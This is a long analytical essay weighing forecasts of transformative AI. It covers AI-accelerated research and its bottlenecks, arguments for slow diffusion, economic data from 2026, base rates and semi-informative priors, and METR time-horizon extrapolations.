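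OpenAI asked its researchers about trade-offs of this kind. They estimated that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. Tadepalli calculates from these answers that the newer AI makes researchers only about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10–12%. He thinks the true effect is larger, but not by much.

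I find that objection persuasive against the figure of 12, but 1.3 is probably too low an estimate of AI's total effect. The comparison was with GPT-5.2, which was already useful for research, rather than with working unaided. It also came from a different company.

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests another cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced *reasoning models*, which learn through trial and error to work through a problem before answering. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by about as much, but not until late 2025. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from the new training method a year later, in which case both companies went through the same speed-up at different times.

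This is a serious rival explanation for the timing of the break, and it is partly consistent with METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It doesn't explain as well why progress was still fast in October 2026. METR attributes that speed mostly to AI, on grounds the public can't examine. A slow period at Anthropic before the break could also have exaggerated the contrast, but the newest unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

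Google's progress is further evidence against a strong feedback loop. Google DeepMind has largely closed the gap in public models within six months, although Tadepalli had expected better internal models to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead. If AI's help with research were already decisive, the company with the weaker internal AI should have fallen further behind. But companies also copy each other's ideas, and a gap between their unreleased models may remain.

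### Thorstad's objections and the bottleneck view

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that an intelligence explosion depends on implausible assumptions about growth. David Chalmers, in a 2010 defence of the singularity, assumed that an increase in intelligence brings a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad sees little reason to believe this. Growth that keeps accelerating is rare, he says, so anyone who predicts it needs very good evidence.

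He also points out that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues calculated in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This is strong evidence that *d* in the feedback equation is positive, but it doesn't show that *d* is larger than *a*. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times over the period, so each doubling increased the research effort needed for the next by only about 15%. If each doubling of AI capability also doubles the amount of research that AI can do, effort grows by 100% when it needs to grow by 15%, so g would be strongly positive. AI software may become harder to improve much faster than chips did, but the example supports the singularity hypothesis more than it undermines it.

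Thorstad also argues that large increases in computing power often bring only modest gains in performance. In chess, for instance, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear growth in playing strength, as measured by ratings. But each fixed gain in rating points multiplies the expected odds against a given opponent by the same factor, so the same progress is roughly exponential when measured in odds. For the feedback loop, how much a better system speeds up research matters more than either measure.

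Thorstad is right about physical limits, but they may not help the argument much. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level intelligence on far less power than a data centre uses. Limits on energy or chip-making could still stop an intelligence explosion early, but Thorstad would have to show that they apply before AI reaches superintelligence, not just that they rule out infinite growth.

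Bottlenecks are a better reason to doubt an explosion. Suppose a research project takes ten days, with eight spent thinking and coding and two spent waiting for an experiment to run. If AI does the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the project takes 2.8 days, which is 3.6 times as fast. If AI does them a hundred times as fast, the project is 4.8 times as fast. Even if AI did them instantly, the experiment would still take two days, so the project could never be more than five times as fast. Feedback can therefore be strong at first and then weaken as experiments take up more of the remaining time.

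Defenders of fast takeoff reply that researchers can adapt. When labour becomes cheap and chips are scarce, a company can favour ideas it can test with smaller experiments, and better research taste can make each experiment more informative. One Anthropic researcher told METR that some experiments never got done because coding up an idea took a day or two, and that staff now try far more with AI's help. This suggests that labour was the tighter limit until recently, though trying more ideas also uses more computing power, which could bring the limit on computing power closer. Today's bottleneck may ease, but the conditions that now make feedback strong will also change.

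The step from automated AI research to superintelligence is also uncertain. Tadepalli's point that progress in other fields may require data from those fields applies even if Anthropic's acceleration is entirely real and AI caused all of it. Companies can grade a coding task automatically, which helps them train AI to do it, but they can't so easily grade advice about running a hospital or negotiating a treaty. The AI Futures Project concedes that its model translates skill at AI research into general ability only very roughly, and Lifland lengthened his timelines in part because a shortage of data might slow progress.

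Automated researchers might solve this problem too. People learn new jobs from far fewer examples than current AI needs, so there must be much more efficient ways of learning, and superhuman researchers would have good reason to look for them. Nobody knows how long that search would take. Some evidence takes time to produce however intelligent the researcher is. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, unless someone finds a reliable way to learn the answer without it.

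## Business as usual as a forecast

Bottlenecks may limit how much AI can help improve itself, or its products may take decades to reach hospitals and factories. In either case, 2035 will look much like 2026. Long-term budgets and pension plans generally assume something like this.

To make business as usual testable, suppose it means two things. Until the end of 2035 the world economy grows by no more than 5% a year on average over any three years, compared with about 3% recently. And the share of adults with jobs in rich countries stays within the range of the past thirty years. This could come true in three ways:

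- *Plateau*: AI's capabilities level off near where they are now.
- *Slow spread*: capabilities keep growing, but people and organisations take decades to put them to use.
- *Steady growth*: AI spreads widely, but the economy still grows at about its recent rate.

The predictions that AI will plateau, spread slowly, or leave economic growth steady each need evidence. A plateau requires a ceiling close to what AI can already do. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of what might follow human-level AI, leaves open whether progress will soon level off near human intelligence. AI will spread slowly only if it faces obstacles that better AI doesn't remove. For growth to stay steady, there must be a reason a technology in use everywhere would add no more to output than earlier ones did.

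American income per head has grown by roughly 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. Perhaps each new technology made up for the fading contribution of an older one, and AI will do the same, keeping growth steady. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several growth forecasts. Goldman Sachs estimates that widespread use of AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years, or only about 0.7 percentage points a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks growth could reach 30% a year by the end of the decade, a rate that would double the economy in less than three years.

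Business as usual has one advantage over singularity scenarios, because any of the three routes leads to it. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a plateau, a 40% chance of slow spread if there is no plateau, and a 50% chance of steady growth if neither happens. Business as usual then has a probability of 10% + 0.9 × 40% + 0.9 × 0.6 × 50%, or 73%. But the obstacles to a singularity may disappear together. AI as good as the best engineers and managers could help firms adopt it and also ease whatever was limiting output. If it did both, the 40% and the 50% would be too high.

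### The case for slow spread

The fullest argument that AI will spread slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They expect AI's transformative effects to take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the label doesn't imply small effects. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference keynote, Narayanan calls AI transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution. That is the usual threshold for transformative AI, so the disagreement is more about speed than eventual importance.

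Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages, each with its own limit on speed. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models. Companies turn the methods into products, and people start using them. Finally, organisations, laws and habits change to suit the products. Benchmarks mostly measure progress in methods, and that progress does not by itself speed up the later stages.

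Unreliability can keep a method from becoming a useful product. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time. Benchmarks can also test the wrong thing. Narayanan notes in slides on the essay that AI can pass the bar exam, but answering bar exam questions isn't a lawyer's job.

Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Slow adoption then slows improvement, because developers learn from use. Self-driving car companies needed experience on real roads but had to expand their fleets gradually for safety,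 and the process took over two decades.

The essay's main historical example is electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electric motors had little visible effect on productivity until the 1920s, when its growth accelerated sharply. In 1899 they supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, and owners who only replaced that engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which required new buildings, new training and a lot of trial and error.

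Steam's gains also came slowly. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that they came only after 1830, because steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy (IMF 2025). An economist quoted by Fortune (July 2026) says technologies typically take 20 to 30 years to spread across regions, occupations and firms. Counted from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, that would put AI's main effects in the 2040s.

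### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most eager adopters will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needs meetings, money and training to install a sepsis tool, but a doctor can ask ChatGPT about a treatment plan without anyone's approval. In one study, 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The paper attributes this to AI being so general, and so much like a human assistant, that people can fit it into their existing work. If so, the comparison with electricity is misleading, because factories had to be rebuilt before they could make good use of electricity.

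These surveys count how many people use AI but don't measure how much their work has changed. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this point about a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most used it so little that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure of importance, since an official could set a country's tariffs after one session with a chatbot. This is a fair point about influential decisions, but it is less convincing about total output, most of which comes from hours of ordinary work.

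The more important part of the reply is that the AI Futures Project's scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own latest models. If AI greatly speeds up their research, then even with slow adoption elsewhere, the systems on offer to hospitals in 2030 could be very different from the ones hospitals are now slow to buy.

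The two sides also disagree about how fast AI can learn from the real world. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars may have taken two decades only because past AI learned inefficiently. But a car that learns quickly must still be shown to be safe. American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles driven, so a regulator would need about 300 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that a car is at least as safe. Simulations and data on minor crashes can reduce that figure if the regulator trusts them.

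Narayanan and Kapoor originally said that their argument would hold even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast. In the July 2026 keynote, Narayanan is more guarded, saying the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example from AI improving itself. He still thinks no achievement in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. But the forecast of slow spread now depends on there being no discontinuity, so anyone who relies on it has to judge how likely one is.

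### Growth, jobs and AI use in 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That is fast for a rich country, but quarterly rates vary widely. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports 4% for the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% for the fourth. Data centres also add to output as soon as companies build them, whether or not they turn out to be useful.

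Productivity is a better guide to whether AI is helping people produce more. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve find that AI's effects on productivity have been small so far. Productivity growth has risen in recent years, but they think most of the rise came before generative AI spread. The economist Alex Imas disagrees. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, he wrote in March 2026 that revised figures were showing signs of gains from AI. The timing of the rise favours the Federal Reserve economists, but even they think large and lasting effects are likely later.

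Employment has changed little. The journalist Derek Thompson observed in 2026 that American unemployment was still under 5% and that radiologists' jobs and wages were growing. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Carollo and colleagues did find some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations. Baslandze and colleagues, writing for the Japanese research institute RIETI, surveyed senior corporate decision-makers and found small net effects on employment in the near term, with larger cuts at larger firms and a shift from routine clerical work towards skilled technical jobs.

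Adoption has been quick but shallow. *More than Just Plug & Play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents British survey data in which 44% of firms with 250 or more employees use AI, compared with only 24% of those with fewer than ten. The researchers also find that AI adoption is more closely associated with good management than the adoption of other technologies is, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Executives told Peck for *AI's anti-change agents* (2026) that most companies have given workers AI tools and haven't worked out what to do next.

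Narayanan and Kapoor report that AI use during 0.5–3.5% of working hours raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875%. Both ends of that range imply that an hour of work with AI produces 25% more than an hour without it. If people got the same benefit in every working hour, productivity would rise by 25%. Spread over a decade, that would add 2.3% a year, taking world growth from about 3% to a little over 5%. So AI that only assists people, at the 2024 rate of benefit, could barely exceed business as usual even if everyone used it all day. Growth of 30% a year requires AI that replaces workers or greatly speeds up invention.

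The economic data up to late 2026 fit slow spread well, but they are weak evidence for it, because people who expect rapid change didn't predict much economic effect by now either. The AI Futures Project wrote in 2025 that AI would begin a loop of self-improvement in two to ten years, and in *The economic alignment problem*'s version of Aschenbrenner's scenario, growth doesn't reach 15% until 2027. Suppose there was a 95% chance of seeing data like these if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, and an 85% chance if the AI Futures Project is. Someone who initially gave each side a 50% chance of being right should now give Narayanan and Kapoor only 53%.

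Economists also have reason to expect productivity to disappoint before it rises, because firms spend heavily on new equipment and reorganisation before they see the benefits. This pattern is called the *productivity J-curve*. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, said that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data", according to Fortune (February 2026). Slok wrote that AI might or might not have a J-curve effect, and flat data are compatible with both possibilities.

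On some views, growth figures would give no warning of an AI catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, says he mainly expects that growth "stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead". Another year of ordinary growth would not count against his view.

### Who has the burden of proof

Many people think that anyone who predicts a transformation has more to prove than someone who predicts continuity, because crazy things rarely happen and extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The philosopher Dan Williams describes this attitude in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026).

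This is correct as a rule about probability. A claim is extraordinary if its starting probability is low, and evidence is extraordinary if it is much more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Such evidence can be dull. Suppose your chance of winning a lottery is one in ten million, and the lottery's website wrongly shows a losing ticket as the winner only once in a billion times. If you see your number there, you should be 99% sure you have won. So the question is how low the starting probability for transformative AI should be.

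In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, estimated that AI able to automate all the work needed to speed up science had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060. He took seriously the reaction that this was too wild to believe. He thought people who react this way have a simple way of looking at the question that makes the claim seem very unlikely. For example, someone who hears that a new company will be the next Google thinks of the many start-ups that were not.

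One such way is to count centuries. Karnofsky suspected that powerful AI might make this the most important century in history. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If our future is as long as our past, a randomly chosen century has a chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 of being the most important. This century is unusual, though. People invented computers less than a hundred years ago, and the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history. Allowing for some of these facts, Karnofsky arrives at about 1 in 1,000. Raising that to 20% would take further evidence that is about 250 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

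The heavy burden of proof comes from asking whether this is the most important century. Someone who asks instead how often researchers reach a goal after seventy years of trying will start from a much higher probability, though both questions may be about the same event. Nobody has shown that the first question is the natural one to ask.

Karnofsky also distrusts rules that dismiss any claim that sounds wild. Presumably some people will live in the most important century, and such a rule would lead them to conclude that they don't. This is a good objection to an absolute rule, but it doesn't show that most people shouldn't follow the rule, since it would give most of them the right answer.

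The AI Futures Project uses the start of the COVID-19 pandemic to make a similar argument. On March 3, 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two groups, "growthers", who extrapolated the curve of infections, and "base-raters", who thought very bad outcomes unlikely because the world doesn't usually change quickly. The growthers were right. The AI Futures Project chose an example that suits its case, and acknowledges that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing. The pandemic shows that base rates can fail badly when something is growing exponentially, but not how often this happens.

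### A century of growth or ten millennia

Business as usual probably seems like the ordinary case mainly because economic growth has been steady. Karnofsky accepts that the world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and says this makes him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036. But growth must have been far slower for most of history and then accelerated. World output is now about $100 trillion a year, and if it had always grown by 2% a year, it would have been only about $250,000 a thousand years ago.

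In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted three periods of steady growth to estimates of world output over two million years. Under hunting, output doubled roughly every quarter of a million years. Farming cut this to roughly a thousand years, and industry to about fifteen. Output grew around a hundred times as fast in each new period as in the one before. Hanson thought this weakly suggested that another such jump might come within a century, after which the economy would double in days or weeks.

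Two jumps are very little evidence, and the estimated chance of another depends on whether one counts in centuries or in doublings of output. Two jumps in about a hundred centuries suggest a chance of roughly 2% per century. But in Hanson's data each period lasted until output had grown a few hundredfold, which is eight or nine doublings. The world economy has grown roughly a hundredfold since 1800, or nearly seven doublings, so counting in doublings puts the next jump within decades.

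In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a report for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman fitted a single accelerating curve instead. More people have more ideas, which let the economy support still more people, so growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. People now expect the same kind of feedback from AI. According to Karnofsky, the curve implies explosive growth (more than 30% a year) by some date between 2043 and 2065.

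Roodman warns that the curve doesn't fully fit the industrial revolution and that people should read its projection loosely. The projection also assumes that people have more children as they get richer, but now they have fewer. The old acceleration might resume if machines could do the work of the missing people. But the AI forecast is about whether machines can do that work, so Roodman's curve can't provide independent support for it.

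In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus argued that growth would accelerate sharply only if computing could easily replace other inputs, such as workers. He looked for signs of this, including faster productivity growth, in economic data from recent decades and concluded that a singularity was not near. This is better evidence about the near future than a curve fitted to ancient population estimates, since the economy of 2026 is much more like the economy of 2010 than any ancient one. But most of the data come from before AI could do much of the work it would have to take over to meet Nordhaus's condition.

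Steady growth therefore looks normal over the past century, but over the past ten millennia it looks like the latest of several phases. Economic theory doesn't settle which record to base a forecast on. In another Open Philanthropy report, on whether AI could cause explosive growth by 2100, Tom Davidson concluded that both explosive growth and stagnation were plausible.

### Seventy years without success

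Davidson also tried to set a starting probability for AGI using as little information about AI as possible. He called the results *semi-informative priors*. A prior is the probability someone assigns before looking at the detailed evidence. He imagined a person who went into isolation when AI research began and heard each year only how much effort had gone into it and whether it had succeeded.

The method develops a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who considered how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. For AI, each year since the field's founding conference at Dartmouth College in 1956 counts as one attempt. After *n* failures in a row, Laplace's rule gives the next attempt a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success. The chance of at least one success in the next *m* attempts is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 70 failures, the chance of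 success within the next ten years is therefore 10/81, or about 12%.

Before any attempts, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, which is far too high for AGI in 1956. Davidson preferred a first-year chance of about 1 in 300. If the first-year chance is 1/*k*, the formula becomes *m*/(*k* − 1 + *n* + *m*), and Laplace's rule is the case *k* = 2. With *k* = 300, the chance for the next ten years is 10/379, or about 2.6%.

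The past seventy years give some evidence about *k*. On Laplace's starting point, the chance of seventy straight failures was 1/71, or 1.4%. With *k* = 300, it was 299/369, or 81%. The record is therefore strong evidence against Laplace's starting point, and against AGI having been very easy. But it is hardly any evidence that AGI will never come, because if AGI were impossible, the chance of seventy failures would be 100%, which is only slightly more than 81%.

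Calendar years are also a poor measure of effort, since far more people and computers work on AI now than in 1956. One can instead count each tenfold increase in the computing power used for the largest AI training run as one attempt. There have been about 21 such increases. If the computing power keeps quadrupling every year, there will be six more in ten years, and Laplace's rule gives a probability of 6/28, or 21%. If it grows only a hundredfold over the decade, there will be two more, and the probability is 2/24, or 8%.

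One could also count every unit of computation as an attempt. If the cumulative total doubles each year, people will use 1,023 times as much computation in the next ten years as in all of history so far. Laplace's rule then gives a 99.9% probability of success within those ten years.

| One attempt is | Failures so far | Attempts in the next ten years | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year, with Laplace's rule | 70 | 10 | 12% |
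| A year, starting at 1 in 300 | 70 | 10 | 2.6% |
| A tenfold increase in computing power, with fast growth | 21 | 6 | 21% |
| A tenfold increase in computing power, with slow growth | 21 | 2 | 8% |
| A unit of computation, with yearly doubling | *n* | 1,023*n* | 99.9% |

The last row is absurd because it treats a trillion repetitions of the same calculation as a trillion separate chances of success. We reject it because of what we know about research, but the method was supposed to work without that kind of knowledge. The arithmetic is objective once someone has chosen the unit and the starting probability, but those choices determine most of the answer.

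Davidson was open about this. Karnofsky reports that Davidson's best guess, as of 2021, was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100, with a range from 5% to 35%. These ranges are effectively imprecise credences. They are useful because they rule out a starting probability as low as one in a million for someone with no other information about AI. Later evidence therefore doesn't have to be extraordinary to make transformative AI a serious possibility.

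However, the method ignores nearly everything people know about AI. The person in isolation would give the same answer in 2026 whether AI had stalled at playing draughts or could do most of a programmer's job. That makes 12% or 2.6% a reasonable first estimate, but one that needs adjusting for what is known about AI.

### Whether uncertainty favours the status quo

Knightian uncertainty doesn't support planning for business as usual, though people who think the odds of transformative AI are unknowable often do so. If the evidence allows any probability from 10% to 60% for transformative AI by 2035, it also allows any probability from 40% to 90% for its absence, and both ranges are 50 points wide. The absence of transformative AI also wouldn't guarantee business as usual, since a war or a financial crash could still break the trend.

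Narayanan and Kapoor's position shows how hard it is to avoid making a forecast. They write that they haven't tried to quantify probabilities, and they reject estimates of AI risk as lacking a proper foundation. But they also say they are describing the "median outcome", which means events are as likely to outpace it as to fall short of it. That is a statement of probability, and it has no firmer foundation than a median date from the AI Futures Project. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call their worldview "almost tautological". That may be true of the general idea that people adapt to technology gradually, but it isn't true of the prediction that AI's transformative effects will take decades.

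They also propose to treat some risks as *speculative*, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers thought in early 2025 had a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the question. They consider the risk of an AI catastrophe speculative, but not the risk of nuclear war. The AI Futures Project answers that forecasters can't agree about nuclear war either. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%. And a risk that might be zero is still a risk until someone finds out, which is why it would have been foolish to ignore the asteroid before astronomers had made the measurements.

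Unforeseen events don't clearly support either side. The twentieth century was full of them, including two world wars and the invention of the computer, yet long-run American growth stayed near 2% a year. Economic totals can be much steadier than the events behind them. But farming and industry were also unforeseen, and they changed the growth rate.

Business as usual is a strong forecast for 2027, because firms rarely reorganise within a year and national growth rates seldom change much. It gets weaker with each further year, as AI has more time to improve and organisations have more time to adapt. In November 2026 Kevin Warsh, chair of the Federal Reserve, said the central bank was studying three possible outcomes, ranging from faster growth with stable employment to job losses and falling share prices (International Business Times, *AI Could Boost US Economy Or Cost Americans Jobs*, 2026).

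## What present technology and near-term trends can show

Forecasters who expect transformative AI soon usually start with a chart and extend the line. Getting from today's charts to transformative AI takes three inferences:

1. The inputs to AI, mainly chips and money, will continue to grow.
2. Growing inputs will continue to produce more capable systems.
3. The capability that tests measure will turn into transformative effects.

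Extrapolating from current trends to transformative AI depends on three assumptions, all of which have to hold. Suppose someone is 95% confident that inputs will keep growing until 2030, 80% confident that capability will follow if they do, and 60% confident that transformative effects will follow from that. The chance that the whole extrapolation works is then 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 46%. The chance of transformative AI could be higher, because it could still arrive later or through a method that current trends don't capture.

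In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues rated the consistency and independence of the signals that forecasters rely on, but not how well each signal predicts a date. The last column updates their ratings to December 2026, for forecasts about two years ahead.

| Signal | Inference it supports | RAND's rating | Updated rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | Inputs grow | High | High, because companies have already ordered much of it |
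| Capital investment | Inputs grow | High | Medium, because revenue growth has become uneven |
| Scaling laws | Inputs produce capability | Medium | Medium, because new methods explain much of the recent progress |
| Forecasts moving earlier | All three | High | Medium, because many forecasters react to the same few reports |
| Particular arrival dates | All three | Low | Low |
| Economic forecasts | Capability has effects | Low | Low |

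### Chips, money and scaling laws

Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and that the largest training runs cost between $100 million and $1 billion. If computing power keeps growing fivefold a year while chips do 40% more work per dollar each year, the cost of the largest run will rise about 3.6-fold a year. Starting from $1 billion in 2026, it would reach about $160 billion in 2030 and $26 trillion in 2034, a quarter of what the world now produces in a year. The richest companies might be able to pay $160 billion, but nobody could pay $26 trillion, so this trend has to slow by the early 2030s unless AI has made the economy much larger by then.

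Money for AI development has to come from investors or customers. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold partway through 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Their combined growth speeds up even if neither company's does, because Anthropic becomes a larger share of the total. Todd asked whether Anthropic could keep growing tenfold a year. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's revenue rose about 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second. A quarterly rise of 47% is about 4.7-fold a year.

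The second inference rests partly on *scaling laws*, which describe how a model's prediction error falls as its developers use more computing power and data. If the error is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, for example, every tenfold increase in computing power cuts it by 11%. Relationships of this form have held over several orders of magnitude. But the error measures how well a model predicts text, and no formula can be used to work out from an 11% reduction whether the model could run a research project. Developers may also run out of good text to train on. Sarma and colleagues cite one estimate that this will happen between 2026 and 2032.

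Recent progress has relied heavily on *reinforcement learning*, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, and the gains from adopting it might not repeat. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also considers the possibility that many better algorithms work only in larger training runs. In that case, software progress would slow when growth in computing power did, and the first two inferences would fail together. He thinks the recent doubling of Anthropic's pace rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would block any large speed-up from AI labour, but does not rule out the possibility that a shortage will do so later.

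### How METR measures a time horizon

METR produces the chart that forecasters of automated coding have relied on most, which shows the *time horizons* of AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates it.

METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can grade. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do them as quickly as possible, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then gives each AI system several attempts at each task. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, using the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

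success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives an 80% success rate.

In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted METR's time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply that *k* is about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would succeed at 26% of eight-hour tasks, and its 99% horizon would be only about 29 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them properly would take many more very short tasks, so the 29-second estimate shows only how fast the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises.

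People often misread these numbers. The two hours in a two-hour horizon is the time a person needs for the task, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The professionals were also new to the work, like freelancers on their first day, and an employee who knew the project would often need less time.

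Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 4.9 hours in November 2025, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview but warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the 50% horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. The doubling time is 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

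### From three hours to a month

In April 2026, the best horizon at 80% success was about three hours. Reaching a month of work, or 167 hours, would take a 56-fold increase, which is 5.8 doublings. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it will reach a month in about 41 months, in September 2029. If it doubles every four months, it will get there in 23 months, in March 2028.

Forecasters also disagree about how long the horizon must be. The AI Futures Project defines an *automated coder* as an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant dismissing all its human software engineers. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By August they were unsure which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one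 would be.

The dates also depend on whether growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time, or *superexponential*, with each doubling faster than the last. One reason to expect superexponential growth is that a person who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year project. If AI ever matched people on tasks of every length, its horizon would be unlimited, but a horizon with a constant doubling time always stays finite.

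The table shows how many months it would take to reach each horizon from April 2026. In the last column, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

| 80% horizon needed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doublings that shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 41 | 23 | 18 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 66 | 38 | 25 |
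| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 77 | 44 | 27 |

The dates in the table range from late 2027 to late 2032, although they all start from the same measurement. Lowering the required horizon from three years to one, as Kokotajlo did, moves the date 11 months earlier if the horizon doubles every seven months, but only about two months earlier if each doubling takes less time than the last.

METR found that an exponential curve fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. It saw no sign of a slowdown towards a ceiling, but a curve with a ceiling also looks exponential early on. The doubling time has shortened since, though that could be a one-time change. One reply to tdo took GPT-5's figure of 25 minutes as strong evidence against superexponential growth. Eight months later the best figure was about seven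 times as long, a doubling roughly every three months.

To depend less on horizons, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also forecast from *coding uplift*, or how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the part above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which would take 21 months, until May 2028. But estimates of current uplift differ widely. Reaching 20 would take 33 months from 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study from February, and 13 months from 4, the average in Anthropic's own staff survey.

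A third method uses revenue, and the forecasters were surprised that all three methods gave similar dates. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, though the same three people chose the inputs for each method.

### Which part of the past to extend

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* shows how much a forecast depends on the trend chosen. The research organisation Epoch AI calculates this combined score by jointly estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, so models tested on different benchmarks can be compared on one scale. Progress on the index sped up in 2024, and Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had since been rising by about 14 points a year.

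Suppose the best score had been rising by 7 points a year before the change. At the end of 2024, a forecaster could have predicted a three-year gain of 21 points from the long record or 42 from the recent one. The long record contains more data, but the recent one may reflect the methods that companies will use. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of even the faster trend. By then METR had found that progress on Anthropic's internal version of the index had roughly doubled after October 2025. This gave the forecaster a third slope to consider, and the choice of which to extend depends on what caused the speed-up.

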